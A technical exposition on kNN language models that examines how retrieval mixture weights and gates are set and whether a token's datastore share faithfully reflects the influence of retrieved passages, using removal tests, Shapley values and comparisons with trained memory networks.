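A gate can use a measure of similarity other than distances between the model's own vectors. When Drozdov and colleagues sorted contexts into buckets by TF-IDF similarity, test perplexity was 15.54, almost the same as the 15.50 they got with the model's vectors. With 64 neighbours or fewer, TF-IDF was slightly better.

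This double use of distance matters more for credit than for prediction. A neighbour's credit is λ · w_i / p, where w_i is its softmax weight, so with a distance-based gate, moving the nearest neighbour closer can raise both λ and w_i. In the soup example, the neighbours are at squared distances of 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0. With α at 0.3, NEST's formula turns the ratio of 0.25 into a datastore weight of 0.62, which gives the datastore a 68% share of "salt". Moving the nearest neighbour from 1.0 to 0.5 raises that share to 90%. With a fixed weight of 0.25, the same move would raise it only from 30% to 33%. Small errors in distance, such as those from an approximate search, can therefore change the share much more when the datastore's weight also depends on distance.

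### Distances on different scales

Squared distances have no natural unit, which is a problem for any gate that depends on their magnitude. In the worked example, suppose another base model produces the same vectors at twice the length. The distances of the close neighbours become 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.0, and the trust weight falls from 0.75 to 0.36. The total cost of retrieval rises to 1.61, so the gate switches off even though the neighbours, their order and their votes are the same. Retuning ζ could compensate, but a value of ζ or w from one system can't be interpreted in another.

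Biau and Boyer scaled their digit vectors to length 1, which keeps distances small. Without such scaling, the trust weight w in a kNN-LM would be close to zero even for an excellent match. In Khandelwal and colleagues' rugby example, the top passage got 0.998 of the softmax weight among 1,024 neighbours. The sum of exp(−d_j) can then be at most 1/0.998, and w at most about 0.001. Averaging over all the neighbours also lowers w when only one passage is a good match, though such a passage is often the most useful kind.

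Some systems don't use squared distance. *GNN-LM* (2021) compares vectors by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them, and divides the similarity by a temperature. Buckets can work with any such measure because they depend only on the order of the contexts, but their boundaries and weights have to be recomputed for each new system.

NEST's ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the distances, so Li and colleagues could use the same α and τ for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. But the ratio also ignores absolute distance. Neighbours at distances from 100 to 400 get the same weight as neighbours at distances from 1 to 4, even if the first set is irrelevant.

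The ratio also depends on the farthest neighbour, and therefore on how many neighbours the search returns. In the soup example, the passage at 4.0 has only 3% of the softmax weight, but leaving it out raises the ratio from 0.25 to 0.40. The datastore's weight then drops from 0.62 to 0.27, and its share of the probability of "salt" falls from 68% to 32%. A single neighbour would rarely matter this much among 1,024, but a change from 1,024 neighbours to 64 could easily shift the datastore's weight for every prediction.

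### Tokens that retrieval rules out

In the original soup example, no neighbour has "pepper" as its value, so p_kNN is zero for a word that can come next. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which makes the retriever's c_R infinite, so the on-off gate has to stay off whatever the distances are. But if the true probabilities are those of the mixture at 0.25, using that weight lowers perplexity from 2.80 to 2.75. The on-off gate can't get this benefit because it can only ignore retrieval or rely on it completely.

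Such zeros are normal in language. Xu and colleagues retrieved 1,024 neighbours with a vocabulary of 33,000 tokens, so at most about 3% of the vocabulary could have a retrieval probability above zero. The actual share is far smaller because many neighbours store the same next token. In nearly every context, a token outside that set could come next, so the rule as written would almost never turn retrieval on.

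Biau and Boyer's proof sets 0 · log 0 to 0, which covers labels that can't occur but not possible labels missing from the neighbours. In their theorem, the number of neighbours grows without limit, so every possible label eventually appears, but their artificial test uses only 30. In parts of that test, one of the three labels has a true probability below 0.1% and will usually be missing from the neighbours, yet the published map shows the gate switching on there. The program presumably replaces zeros with some small number, although Biau and Boyer don't mention one, and its size can affect whether the gate switches on. A missing label with a true probability of 1% adds 0.28 to the retriever's loss if the replacement is 10⁻¹², but only 0.05 if it is 0.01.

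A simpler remedy is to keep λ below 1. The bucket gate stops at 0.95, and NEST's formula with α at 0.3 can't exceed about 0.953. Both leave the base model at least 4.7% of the weight, so every token keeps a probability above zero and the loss stays finite. Biau and Boyer also mention a continuous version of their gate, whose best λ can be found numerically for each query. For the soup example without a distance penalty, that gate would set λ to 0.25.

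## Testing the share by taking retrieved contexts away

Once a fixed setting or a gate supplies λ, we can calculate each token's datastore share r exactly. But this share may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match how much the retrieved contexts influenced the prediction. The most direct check is to remove retrieved contexts and see how the prediction changes.

### The case for trusting the share

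Su, Li and Lease (2023) argue in *Wrapper Boxes* that nearest-neighbour classifiers provide inherently faithful explanations. They fine-tuned language models for two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then replaced each model's final layer with a program that finds the five training examples whose vectors are closest to the new text's and outputs their most common label. Accuracy changed by less than 1% on both tasks for each of three models.

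The five voters fully explain the decision because the program must have consulted them and no others. Su and colleagues note that the explanation becomes unfaithful only if it leaves out some of the examples the program used. Influence functions, by contrast, estimate after the fact which training examples affected a neural network's prediction, and the estimate can be misleading.

Much of this carries over to a kNN-LM. Its retrieval distribution comes from k known entries with known weights, and the retrieval term and the base model's term sum exactly to the final probability. But Su and colleagues' classifier predicts only from its neighbours, so its equivalent of the datastore share is always 100%, whereas a kNN-LM also has a base model that might have made much the same prediction alone.

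Even for the classifier, knowing which examples voted doesn't tell us what would change the result. Su and colleagues measured this by repeatedly deleting the nearest example with the winning label, letting the next-nearest example into the vote each time, until the decision flipped. The median number of deletions was 211 for toxic statements, out of 6,980 training examples, and 77.5 for sentence pairs. So deleting the five examples that voted would usually have left the decision unchanged, because similar examples would have replaced them. They add that needing many deletions can be a sign of a robust classifier.

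### From the share to the removal effect

If we switch off the whole datastore, a token's probability changes from p to p_LM. The base model's term equals both (1 − λ) · p_LM and (1 − r) · p, so

p / p_LM = (1 − λ) / (1 − r)

The logarithm of this ratio to base 2 is the removal effect in bits. One bit means that the datastore doubled the token's probability, and a negative number means that it lowered it. The same equation also gives the fraction of the final probability that disappears with the datastore:

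(p − p_LM) / p = (r − λ) / (1 − λ)

The table applies both formulas, with λ at 0.25, to tokens from Khandelwal and colleagues and from the soup example. The new token, "honour", comes from a text about Anzac Day, when "thousands of people gather" to honour the dead. Retrieval gave it a probability of 0.995, and the base model gave it 0.025.

| Token | Datastore share | p / p_LM | Removal effect (bits) | Fraction of p lost |
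|---|---|---|---|---|
| honour | 93% | 10.7 | 3.42 | 91% |
| development | 73% | 2.76 | 1.47 | 64% |
| develops | 60% | 1.86 | 0.89 | 46% |
| Carmen | 55% | 1.68 | 0.75 | 41% |
| 1998 | 39% | 1.23 | 0.29 | 18% |
| salt | 30% | 1.07 | 0.10 | 7% |
| (any token with r = λ) | 25% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| pepper | 0 | 0.75 | −0.42 | −33% |

With a fixed weight, the share passes the test in the sense that it ranks tokens in the same order as the removal effect, because the ratio always rises with r. But its zero point is wrong. The datastore has no effect on a token's probability when r equals λ, and a share of zero means that the datastore lowered that probability as far as it could. Two fifths of the probability of "1998" appears to come from the datastore, but removing the datastore would lower that probability by less than a fifth.

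The order also depends on measuring the effect as a ratio. Removing the datastore lowers the probability of "1998" by 0.114 and that of "develops" by only 0.006, so ranking by absolute change would put "1998" first, even though "develops" has the larger share.

### Positive shares on tokens that lose probability

These examples are unrepresentative because Khandelwal and colleagues picked cases in which retrieval helped. When He and colleagues compared p_kNN with p_LM on WikiText-103, p_kNN was at least as high for only 39% of tokens. They gave p_kNN a weight of 0.25, so the datastore's share was at least 25% for those tokens and lower for the other 61%, which retrieval made less likely.

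Many of that 61% must have had positive shares, because Nishida et al. found that common tokens almost always turn up among 1,024 neighbours, and the 5,000 most frequent words make up 84% of WikiText-103's training text. He et al. don't count the shares that were exactly zero, so the precise number is unknown. But treating every positive share as a sign that retrieval helped would be wrong for a large part of the text.

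A higher retrieval weight makes it easier to mistake a large datastore share for evidence that the datastore raised a token's probability. On legal text, where a base model trained on news needed a weight of 0.9, p_kNN was at least as high as p_LM for 76% of tokens, so the datastore's share was at least 90% for each of them. But the share can also be large when retrieval lowers the probability. If the base model gives a token 0.50 and retrieval gives it 0.40, the mixture gives it 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41, and the datastore's share is 88%.

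### How a gate can reverse the order

When λ varies between tokens, the share no longer ranks them by removal effect. Here are two invented tokens:

| Weight λ | p_kNN | p_LM | Final p | Datastore share | Removal effect (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 30% | 0.36 |

The first token has twice the share of the second, but removing the datastore wouldn't change its probability. Its share is high only because the gate weighted retrieval heavily at a position where the two components agreed. Removing the datastore would lower the second token's probability by more than a fifth. So shares from a gated system shouldn't be compared across tokens until each has been converted using that token's own λ.

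If every vocabulary item has its own weight, as in *knn-Adapter*, the conversion also needs the factor Z that rescales the probabilities to a sum of one:

p / p_LM = (1 − λ_y) / [(1 − r) · Z]

In the earlier example of that design, "salt" had a share of 12%, above its weight of 0.10, yet its probability fell from 0.50 to 0.49 because Z was 1.05. In such a system, comparing the share with the weight isn't enough to tell whether retrieval raised or lowered a token's probability.

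### Removing one neighbour

Switching off the datastore tests its whole share, but testing the credit for a single passage requires deleting only that passage. For "Carmen", p_kNN is 0.624, p_LM is 0.167 and the final probability is 0.281. The top neighbour, a passage about Mahler, has 0.356 of the softmax weight, so its credit under the formula is 0.25 × 0.356, or 0.089 of the final 0.281.

Deleting that neighbour lowers the final probability of "Carmen" by 0.052, to 0.229, rather than by 0.089, because the remaining weights must still add up to one. "Carmen" keeps a weight of 0.624 − 0.356 = 0.268, and dividing this by the remaining total of 0.644 gives a new p_kNN of 0.416.

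For a general rule, write P for the token's p_kNN and w for the neighbour's softmax weight. If the neighbour has the token as its value, deleting it lowers the final probability by

λ · w · (1 − P) / (1 − w)

If it has another value, deleting it raises the final probability by

λ · w · P / (1 − w)

For the three neighbours of "Carmen" that Khandelwal and colleagues print, this gives:

| End of the stored context | Value | Credit | Change in p if deleted |
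|---|---|---|---|
| "brought five new operas to the theatre, including Bizet's" | Carmen | 0.089 | −0.052 |
| "is based on themes from Georges Bizet's" | opera | 0 | +0.016 |
| "the London premieres of such operas as Bizet's" | Carmen | 0.017 | −0.007 |

The passage with the value "opera" gets no credit, but it changes the probability of "Carmen" more than the third passage does, and in the opposite direction.

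A neighbour's credit is never smaller than the drop from deleting it. The two are equal if no other neighbour has the same value. If all 1,024 neighbours have the same value, deleting any one of them changes nothing, however much credit it has.

Renormalising can also make a negligible passage important. In the rugby example, the top passage has a weight of 0.998, and the passage about the Glebe club has 0.00012. Deleting the top passage leaves a total weight of about 0.002. Scaling that up to 1 raises the Glebe passage's weight to between 0.05 and 0.08, depending on how Khandelwal and colleagues rounded their figures.

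### The effect depends on what fills the gap

Scaling up the remaining neighbours is only one way to fill the gap. For "Carmen", four choices give four answers:

| Removed | Replacement | New p | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top passage | The remaining neighbours, scaled up | 0.229 | −0.052 |
| Top passage | The base model, which takes over the passage's weight | 0.207 | −0.074 |
| Whole datastore | The base model | 0.167 | −0.114 |
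| Every entry with the value "Carmen" | Entries with other values | 0.125 | −0.156 |

The drop of 0.156 in the last row is the whole retrieval term, or 55% of the final probability, which equals the datastore share. So with a fixed λ, the share is the fraction of a token's probability that would disappear if someone removed that token from the datastore as a value. This is a real removal effect, but it is seldom the one people want to know about. The program would still give a quarter of the weight to neighbours that all favour other words, so "Carmen" would end up less likely than under the base model alone.

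After a real deletion, a new search replaces the lost entry with the next-nearest one. This matters a great deal in Su and colleagues' vote, where the replacement gets one vote in five. It hardly matters for a single deletion in a kNN-LM with 1,024 neighbours, because the replacement is farther away than all the others and so gets at most 1/1,024 of the softmax weight. Deleting a long document, or all copies of a passage, can bring in many replacements at once, so the program then needs to search again.

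With a gate that depends on distance, removing a context also changes the datastore's weight. In the soup example, NEST's formula with α at 0.3 gives the datastore a weight of 0.62 and "salt" a probability of 0.59. Deleting the nearest passage raises the ratio of nearest to farthest distance from 0.25 to 0.50, which lowers the weight to 0.12. The probability of "salt" then falls to 0.45, whereas it would fall to 0.24 if the weight stayed at 0.62. Because the gate reduces the loss by shifting weight to the base model, a test that holds λ fixed would exaggerate how much the system depends on that passage.

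### When passages duplicate each other

The drop from deleting one passage can be small because another passage provides the same evidence. Results from He and colleagues suggest that this is common. They shrank the datastore by merging entries with close neighbours that had the same value, then multiplied each surviving entry's softmax score by the number of entries it stood for. Shrinking the WikiText-103 datastore by 40% this way raised perplexity only from 16.65 to 16.86.

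Merging keeps the weight of the entries it removes, so it loses less information than deleting them would. Still, the result suggests that two fifths of the stored contexts contained little that a neighbour didn't. On legal text, merging away the same fraction raised perplexity from 12.64 to 13.33. He et al. suspect that the legal datastore has less redundancy because it is smaller, with 19 million entries compared with 103 million in the other datastore.

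They also tried deleting the entries that seemed least important. An entry scored high if it often ranked near the top in searches using contexts from the training text. This score resembles an entry's total credit over many predictions, except that it ignores whether the entry's value was right. Deleting entries at random worked better than deleting those with the lowest scores. One possible reason is that an entry the search rarely returns may be the only good match when it does appear.

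### Averaging over removals with Shapley values

If two passages provide the same evidence, deleting only one doesn't change the prediction, but deleting both changes it a lot. Shapley values account for this by starting with the base model alone, adding the neighbours one at a time, and averaging each neighbour's effect on the token's probability over every possible order.

Suppose that there are three neighbours at equal distances, two with the value "salt" and one with the value "sugar". Let λ be 0.25 and let the base model give "salt" 0.20. The mixture then gives "salt" a probability of 0.317. Three neighbours can arrive in six orders, and the first "salt" neighbour changes the probability of "salt" as follows:

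- It arrives first in two orders and raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.40.
- It arrives second, after the other "salt" neighbour, in one order and changes nothing.
- It arrives second, after "sugar", in one order and raises the probability from 0.15 to 0.275.
- It arrives last in two orders and raises the probability from 0.275 to 0.317.

The average is 0.101. The same calculation for "sugar" gives −0.086. Compare this with the other two ways of scoring the neighbours:

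| Neighbour | Credit (λ · w) | Drop if deleted alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "salt" | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.101 |
| Second "salt" | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.101 |
| "Sugar" | 0 | −0.083 | −0.086 |
| Total | 0.167 | 0 | 0.117 |

The credits add up to the retrieval term, while the Shapley values add up to 0.317 − 0.20 = 0.117, the effect of removing the whole datastore. The drops from single deletions add up to zero, as they always do when the neighbours have equal weights and the remaining weights are scaled up after each deletion, so they can't show the neighbours' combined effect. Shapley values are therefore better than credits for dividing the datastore's actual effect among passages.

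The drawback is that there are far too many subsets to try. With 1,024 neighbours there are 2^1,024, so practical methods either sample some of them or use a simpler definition of success that doesn't require testing every subset.

*TokenShapley* uses the second approach. It builds a small datastore from the passages in a model's prompt and looks up the neighbours of each word in the response. A set of neighbours scores 1 if those with the response's actual token outweigh those with other tokens, and 0 otherwise. This binary score allows an existing algorithm to calculate exact Shapley values in time proportional to the square of the number of stored tokens. The experiments simplify the calculation further by using only the nearest member of each set to determine the set's score, and by scoring only the ten nearest neighbours.

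That score leaves out p_LM and λ, so a passage can get a high Shapley value for winning the vote even if the base model was already certain of the word. The responses in the experiments also come from ordinary language models that read the passages in their prompts, so nearest neighbours play no part in producing them. The results therefore show how well stored contexts can locate sources, but not whether a kNN-LM's datastore share is faithful.

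Most of the tests compare the chosen source with a label. On 1,319 examples from QuoteSum, where people had marked which passage each key phrase came from, *TokenShapley* picked the right passage 91% to 93% of the time with three different models. A rival method that matches the models' hidden states scored 76% to 84% in the same experiments, although its own developers had reported about 90% for two of the models. On 197 examples from a second collection with hand-made labels, *TokenShapley* was right 82% to 85% of the time, against 62% to 71% for the rival. For answers in 1,000 Wikipedia pages, its F1 score was only slightly higher than the best rival's, at 0.417 against 0.412. Agreement with such labels is evidence that a citation points to the right text, but not that the text influenced the model.

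The last experiment did use removal. *TokenShapley* scored the sentences of 1,000 news articles by their contribution to a model's summary, then measured how far the log probability of the summary dropped without the top-scoring sentences:

| | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hidden states | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| ContextCite, 8 trial removals | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| *TokenShapley* | 1.01 | 1.33 |
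| ContextCite, 64 trial removals | 1.38 | 1.48 |

ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences, reruns the model each time, and fits a score for each sentence to predict the effects of these deletions. It outperforms *TokenShapley* when it has enough trial removals to learn from, as expected, since *TokenShapley* never measures how a removal affects the model. But *TokenShapley* achieves most of ContextCite's performance without rerunning the model.

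### Deleting text that overlaps with the test

The removals so far concern single predictions, but *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* reports removing entries across a whole datastore. Drozdov and colleagues looked for every sequence of eight or more tokens that occurred in both the stored text and the evaluation text. They then dropped the stored entries in a 200-token window around each match and searched the remaining entries, with the same keys as before.

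Such a filter catches text like the passage retrieved for "honour". Its stored context and the test context share long stretches of wording about the Gallipoli campaign, and both end with thousands of people gathering to do something.

The test results are below. The gain in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities, and this gain equals the average removal effect per token.

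| | WikiText-103 | PG-19 (books) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the base model | 18.65 | 50.95 |
| With the full datastore | 16.12 | 43.93 |
| Without overlapping text | 18.05 | 44.97 |
| Gain from the full datastore (bits) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gain without overlapping text (bits) | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The full datastores improved prediction by 0.21 bits per token on both Wikipedia text and books. Removing passages that share long phrases with the test text eliminated more than three quarters of this gain on Wikipedia, but only about one sixth on books. Drozdov and colleagues point out that WikiText-103 contains a lot of duplicate text. On books, retrieval can still use shorter overlaps. For example, a novel by Saki has the words "laying his hand" followed by "affectionately", and after the filtering, the eleventh neighbour was a passage from another novel with the same three words followed by the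 same one.

The bucket gate, which sets λ by the similarity of the top neighbour, lost most of its advantage on Wikipedia too. It lowered test perplexity by 0.62 with the full datastore and by only 0.02 without the overlapping text. On books, its advantage shrank from 0.35 to 0.19. Much of the gate's benefit on WikiText-103 apparently came from giving retrieval more weight when the top neighbour was a near-duplicate.

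The kNN-LM probably does more than copy long phrases. When Khandelwal and colleagues mixed the base model with an n-gram model, which predicts from exact matches of the last few words, perplexity improved by only about 0.2. The filter also removed up to 200 tokens around each match, so it took away passages on the same subject as well as the matching words. A fair control would delete the same number of entries at random, because a smaller datastore makes the model slightly worse in any case.

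This experiment removes near-duplicates and lets the next-best text replace them, which shows how much of the gain depends on near-duplicates. Switching off the datastore leaves only the base model's prediction and so shows how much the datastore adds in total.

### A procedure for testing the share

In work on crediting parts of a prompt, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, say that text influences a model when removing it would substantially change what the model generates. They use two measures to judge credit scores by that standard:

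- The **top-k drop** is how far the log probability of the output falls after the removal of the k highest-scoring sources.
- The **linear datamodeling score** compares many random removals. For each one, add up the scores of the sources that remain, then calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. A score of 1 means that the credits put all the removals in the right order.

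A test that removes text from a prompt can end up measuring the effect of the replacement instead of how well an attribution method assigns credit. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) examined this problem with short film reviews, counting an altered review as abnormal if it was less likely under the model than 99% of the originals. When a mask symbol replaced the supposedly important words, more than 90% of the altered reviews were abnormal for an instruction-tuned model, compared with at most 11% when another language model filled the gaps with fluent words. The ranking of attribution methods stayed much the same from one gap-filling model to another, but changed under cruder replacements.

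Deleting datastore entries avoids abnormal prompts, since the base model still reads the same context. However, the choice of replacement still matters. For "Carmen", deleting the top passage lowers the probability by 0.052 if the remaining neighbours take over its weight, and by 0.074 if the base model does. A test of the share should therefore go through these steps:

1. **Name what you remove.** It could be the whole datastore, one document, one neighbour, or every entry with a certain value. For a claim about a source, remove all of its entries together, along with any copies.
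2. **Name the replacement.** It could be the base model, the remaining neighbours scaled up, or the results of a fresh search. If the system has a gate, let it recalculate λ unless you have a reason to hold λ fixed.
3. **Save the ingredients.** For each token of a fixed text, keep p_LM, λ, and the distances and values of more neighbours than the system uses, so that others can move up. Unless a removal uses up the spare neighbours, testing it then takes only arithmetic, with no further runs of the base model.
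4. **Calculate the new probabilities.** Record the removal effect in bits, and keep the sign, so that tokens the datastore made less likely stay visible.
5. **Compare the effects with the credits.** Use the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score, and include random removals of the same size as a baseline.

The Shapley example has only three neighbours, so it is practical to test all eight subsets, including the full set and the empty one, which leaves only the base model. With the remaining neighbours scaled up, the linear datamodeling score is 0.72 for the credits and 0.88 for the Shapley values. The credits do worse mainly because their total is the same with or without "sugar", although deleting it raises the probability of "salt" from 0.317 to 0.40.

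## How far the datastore's part is the model's own work

Deleting stored text shows how much a prediction depended on it, but the retrieval term also depends on the base model. The keys are the base model's own hidden states, so two passages are neighbours only if the base model gives them similar vectors. The datastore share therefore includes the effect of the base model's representations as well as that of the stored text.

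### The same text with different keys

Khandelwal and colleagues compared six key vectors using the same stored words each time, and the best keys improved perplexity more than twice as much as the worst. The best vector, taken after a normalisation step, gave a perplexity of 16.06. The same vector taken before that step was one of the weaker ones, at 17.06. Some of that gap may come from a difference in scale, since the 2019 formula has no temperature to adjust for it.

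Xu and colleagues tested how much the retrieved tokens help without their distances. They took the base model's distribution, kept only the tokens stored as values of the retrieved neighbours, and mixed the result back into the base model's prediction. At best, this lowered perplexity by 0.5, a small part of the full method's reduction. Most of the gain evidently depends on how close each stored context is to the current one, which the base model's vectors determine.

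The same text also helps a better model less. In another test by Xu and colleagues, a WikiText-103 datastore improved the predictions of DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters) by 0.30 bits per token and those of GPT2-large (774 million) by 0.11.

Removing either the text or the similarity measure can't show how to divide the credit between them, because retrieval needs both. Without text there is nothing to retrieve, and with random keys the neighbours would be an arbitrary sample of the text, which would provide little information beyond how common each word is. Shapley values don't help either, because if neither ingredient is useful alone, each gets exactly half of the gain, regardless of the passage or model.

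### A trained layer in place of the datastore

It is more informative to replace the datastore with something that uses the same hidden state but looks nothing up. In the model that Xu and colleagues trained, the ordinary output layer takes its input from the final feed-forward part. The datastore's keys come from one step earlier, after attention, so a kNN-LM uses two different representations of the context.

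They removed the datastore and trained a second output layer on the attention output. It had one vector for each of the 33,000 vocabulary tokens, or about 34 million numbers in all. The vectors started out random and learned from the training text while the rest of the model stayed fixed. Mixing the new layer's predictions with the base model's in the usual way gave the result in the third row:

| Second component | Perplexity alone | Perplexity of the mixture |
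|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.75 | |
| Datastore, attention output as keys | infinite | 19.10 |
| Trained layer, attention output | 22.58 | 20.35 |
| Datastore, feed-forward output as keys | infinite | 21.10 |
| Trained layer, feed-forward output | 20.92 | 20.69 |
| Second language model, different random start | 21.57 | 18.94 |

Xu and colleagues put the layer's improvement at about 55% of the kNN-LM's. The perplexities in the table give 53%, or 51% when measured in bits per token. The layer by itself predicts worse than the base model, so it must help by making different mistakes. The layer that reads the feed-forward output predicts better alone but improves the base model less when the two are combined, presumably because the base model already uses that output.

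The formula for crediting a token to the retrieved contexts divides the entire retrieval term among them, but a layer that holds no passages provided about half of the average benefit. Some of what neighbours contribute is probably general knowledge about which words follow which contexts. Thousands of other passages could supply the same knowledge, so naming the nearest one as the source of the word "of" would explain very little.

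The layer learned from the same 150 million tokens that filled the datastore, though. So the experiment shows that about half of the gain is possible without looking up passages at prediction time, but not that the model's hidden states could produce that gain without that text.

Enlarging the layer didn't recover the other half. With up to nine vectors per vocabulary token, the mixture's perplexity stayed between 20.35 and 20.70. But perplexity fell almost linearly as Xu and colleagues used a larger fraction of the datastore, which holds about 5,000 vectors per vocabulary token.

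### Why the 55% doesn't apply to single tokens

It is tempting to correct the share by cutting it roughly in half, so that a share of 80% becomes 40% for the text and 40% for the model. Two invented tokens show what goes wrong. The mixture weight for the datastore is 0.25:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | |
| With the trained layer | 0.05 | 0.20 | |
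| With the datastore | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Layer's gain (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Datastore's gain (bits) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Datastore share | 81% | 25% | |

On average, the layer recovers 50% of the datastore's gain, but that figure doesn't describe either token. On token 1, the layer recovers none of the gain, so halving the datastore's share to 41% would understate the contribution of passages that the layer couldn't replace. On token 2, the datastore produced no gain to divide.

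The percentage recovered can exceed 100, so it isn't a share of a total, even for a whole text. In the last row of the earlier table, the base model is mixed with a second language model that has the same architecture but a different random initialization, and the mixture recovers 106% of the kNN-LM's gain. Treating that percentage as the model's share of the credit would leave −6% for the text.

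The datastore still helped when Xu and colleagues added it to combinations of several models. Three language models and a datastore did considerably better than four language models. A second model and the datastore must therefore correct some of the same mistakes, but each must also correct some that the other doesn't. This means we can't use the size of the gain from a second model to work out how much of the datastore's gain depends on stored text.

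### Networks that imitate retrieval

The trained layer learned only from the words that actually came next. *Memory Decoder* instead trains a small Transformer to reproduce retrieval distributions. It first builds a datastore and searches it for every context in the same text, leaving out the context's own entry. It saves each p_kNN and then trains the network to minimise

β · KL(p_kNN ‖ p_mem) + (1 − β) · [−log p_mem(true token)]

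Here p_mem is the network's distribution, and β is 0.5. The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical:

KL(p_kNN ‖ p_mem) = Σ p_kNN(y) · log [p_kNN(y) / p_mem(y)]

Because the saved p_kNN doesn't change during training, minimising this sum is the same as ordinary training towards a blended target, which combines the word that followed this context with the words that followed similar ones. In the soup example, retrieval gives "salt" 0.64 and "sugar" 0.36. If the true next word is "salt", the blended target is 0.82 for "salt" and 0.18 for "sugar", whereas ordinary language-model training would use 1 and 0.

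This objective heavily penalises giving too little probability to tokens that retrieval favours. *Memory Decoder* attributes the objective's success to a heavy penalty for putting probability on tokens that retrieval rules out, but a token with a p_kNN of zero adds nothing to the divergence.

Mixed with four base models in turn, a single network gave these perplexities on WikiText-103:

| | GPT2-small | GPT2-medium | GPT2-large | GPT2-XL |
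|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 24.89 | 18.29 | 15.80 | 14.39 |
| With a datastore (kNN-LM) | 15.62 | 12.95 | 12.21 | 11.30 |
| With an ordinarily trained network | 15.95 | 14.26 | 13.13 | 12.30 |
| With the imitation network | 13.36 | 12.25 | 11.53 | 10.93 |

The imitation network did better than real retrieval in every column, although only the imitation network had a tuned mixture weight. The control in the third row is a network of the same size trained on WikiText-103 in the ordinary way. For GPT2-small, the control achieved 8.9 of the 11.5 points of improvement. Much of the benefit therefore came from training another network on the text, and the retrieval targets added the rest.

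*MLP Memory* uses the same kind of objective, with a weight of 0.4 on the divergence. Its network has no attention and takes only one hidden state of the base model as input, so it resembles the trained layer in the previous experiment but is deeper. A version with a billion parameters raised the average score on five question-answering benchmarks from 32.12 to 36.06 for Mistral-7B and from 32.81 to 35.38 for Llama2-7B. kNN-LMs with datastores built from the same Wikipedia text scored 32.57 with Mistral and 33.16 with Llama2, but they used a borrowed mixture weight of 0.1, while the network's mixture weight was tuned for each task.

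In July 2026, Wei and colleagues applied the *Memory Decoder* method to a datastore of 207 billion tokens. They compressed each key from 4,096 numbers to 256 to make the search feasible, and trained networks of up to 6.9 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Adding the largest network raised Pythia-410M's average score across 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34. Together, the two models scored slightly higher than Pythia-12B (37.24) and have 39% fewer parameters.

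The network, however, began as a fully trained Pythia-6.9B, which scores 36.30 on its own. Most of the rise from 29.86 could therefore come from attaching a much stronger language model, with only about one point coming from the further training and the mixing.

A control experiment is better evidence that the retrieval targets matter. Wei and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained network with an imitation network, each attached to Qwen3-1.7B, using the same size, training text and computing budget for both. On a biology benchmark, the base model scored 5.39, the ordinarily trained network raised this to 13.00, and the imitation network to 23.21. On a legal benchmark, the scores were 26.86, 29.10 and 30.78, in the same order.

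### A share that credits no passage

When p_mem replaces p_kNN, the datastore share becomes the network's share, which can't be traced to any passage. *Memory Decoder* gives an example in which an actor stars alongside Mark Strong and Derek Jacobi. The base model gives "Jacobi" a probability of 0.12%, retrieval gives it 9.39%, and the network gives it 68.94%. The network contributes more than 99.8% of the name's combined probability at any of the weights used for the GPT-2 models, which range from 0.55 to 0.80. The neighbours' own distribution wouldn't account for the network's 68.94%, which is seven times the probability from retrieval.

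Wei and colleagues calculate a "memory share" for the words of an article about the television series *Brooklyn Nine-Nine*:

memory share = p_mem / (p_base + p_mem)

This is r for a mixture weight of 0.5, except for an averaging step for words of several tokens. Many names and descriptive details have high shares. The shares show where the network predicts better than the base model, but not which training article supplied a name.

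Even if the network imitated retrieval's distribution perfectly, it would lose the passages, because many different sets of neighbours produce the same distribution. On 1,024 contexts from the training datastore, the network's top token matched retrieval's in 87% of cases, and making the two distributions equal would have required moving about 8% of the probability on average. Agreement may be lower on new text.

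Wei and colleagues also tested whether their biology network could reproduce its training text. Given the task and the first eight tokens of an answer, it reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for an ordinarily trained network. They interpret this as stronger traceability to the training data. The result is good evidence that the network has kept the text in some form, but it doesn't show whether a particular passage drove some other prediction.

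### Experiments that favour the text

Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether the datastore only supplies a memory of the training text, in which case a network that had memorised the text should be able to replace it. They trained their Transformer without dropout, a technique that discourages memorising by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The model eventually predicted every training token perfectly, but its perplexity on development text was 28.59, much worse than the original model's 17.96. Mixing it with the original model improved the original's perplexity by only 0.1 points, while adding retrieval improved it by 1.9.

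Xu and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They trained a finished model without dropout for 92 more passes through the text. Its perplexity on new text rose to 1,703, and the base model's perplexity fell only from 21.75 to 21.73 when they mixed in its predictions.

Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that memorising text weakens a model's ability to identify similar contexts, whereas a datastore keeps the text without affecting that ability. This is a reason to store the text separately from a model trained in the usual way. It doesn't prove that a datastore is necessary, since the imitation networks store their knowledge in parameters and work well, although they needed a datastore to produce their training targets.

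The strongest evidence that the datastore's text itself contributes to the predictions comes from keeping the model fixed and adding text it never trained on. In the 3-billion-token experiment by Khandelwal and colleagues, about 97% of the datastore was new to the base model, and retrieving from the full datastore worked better than training a model of the same size on the same text.

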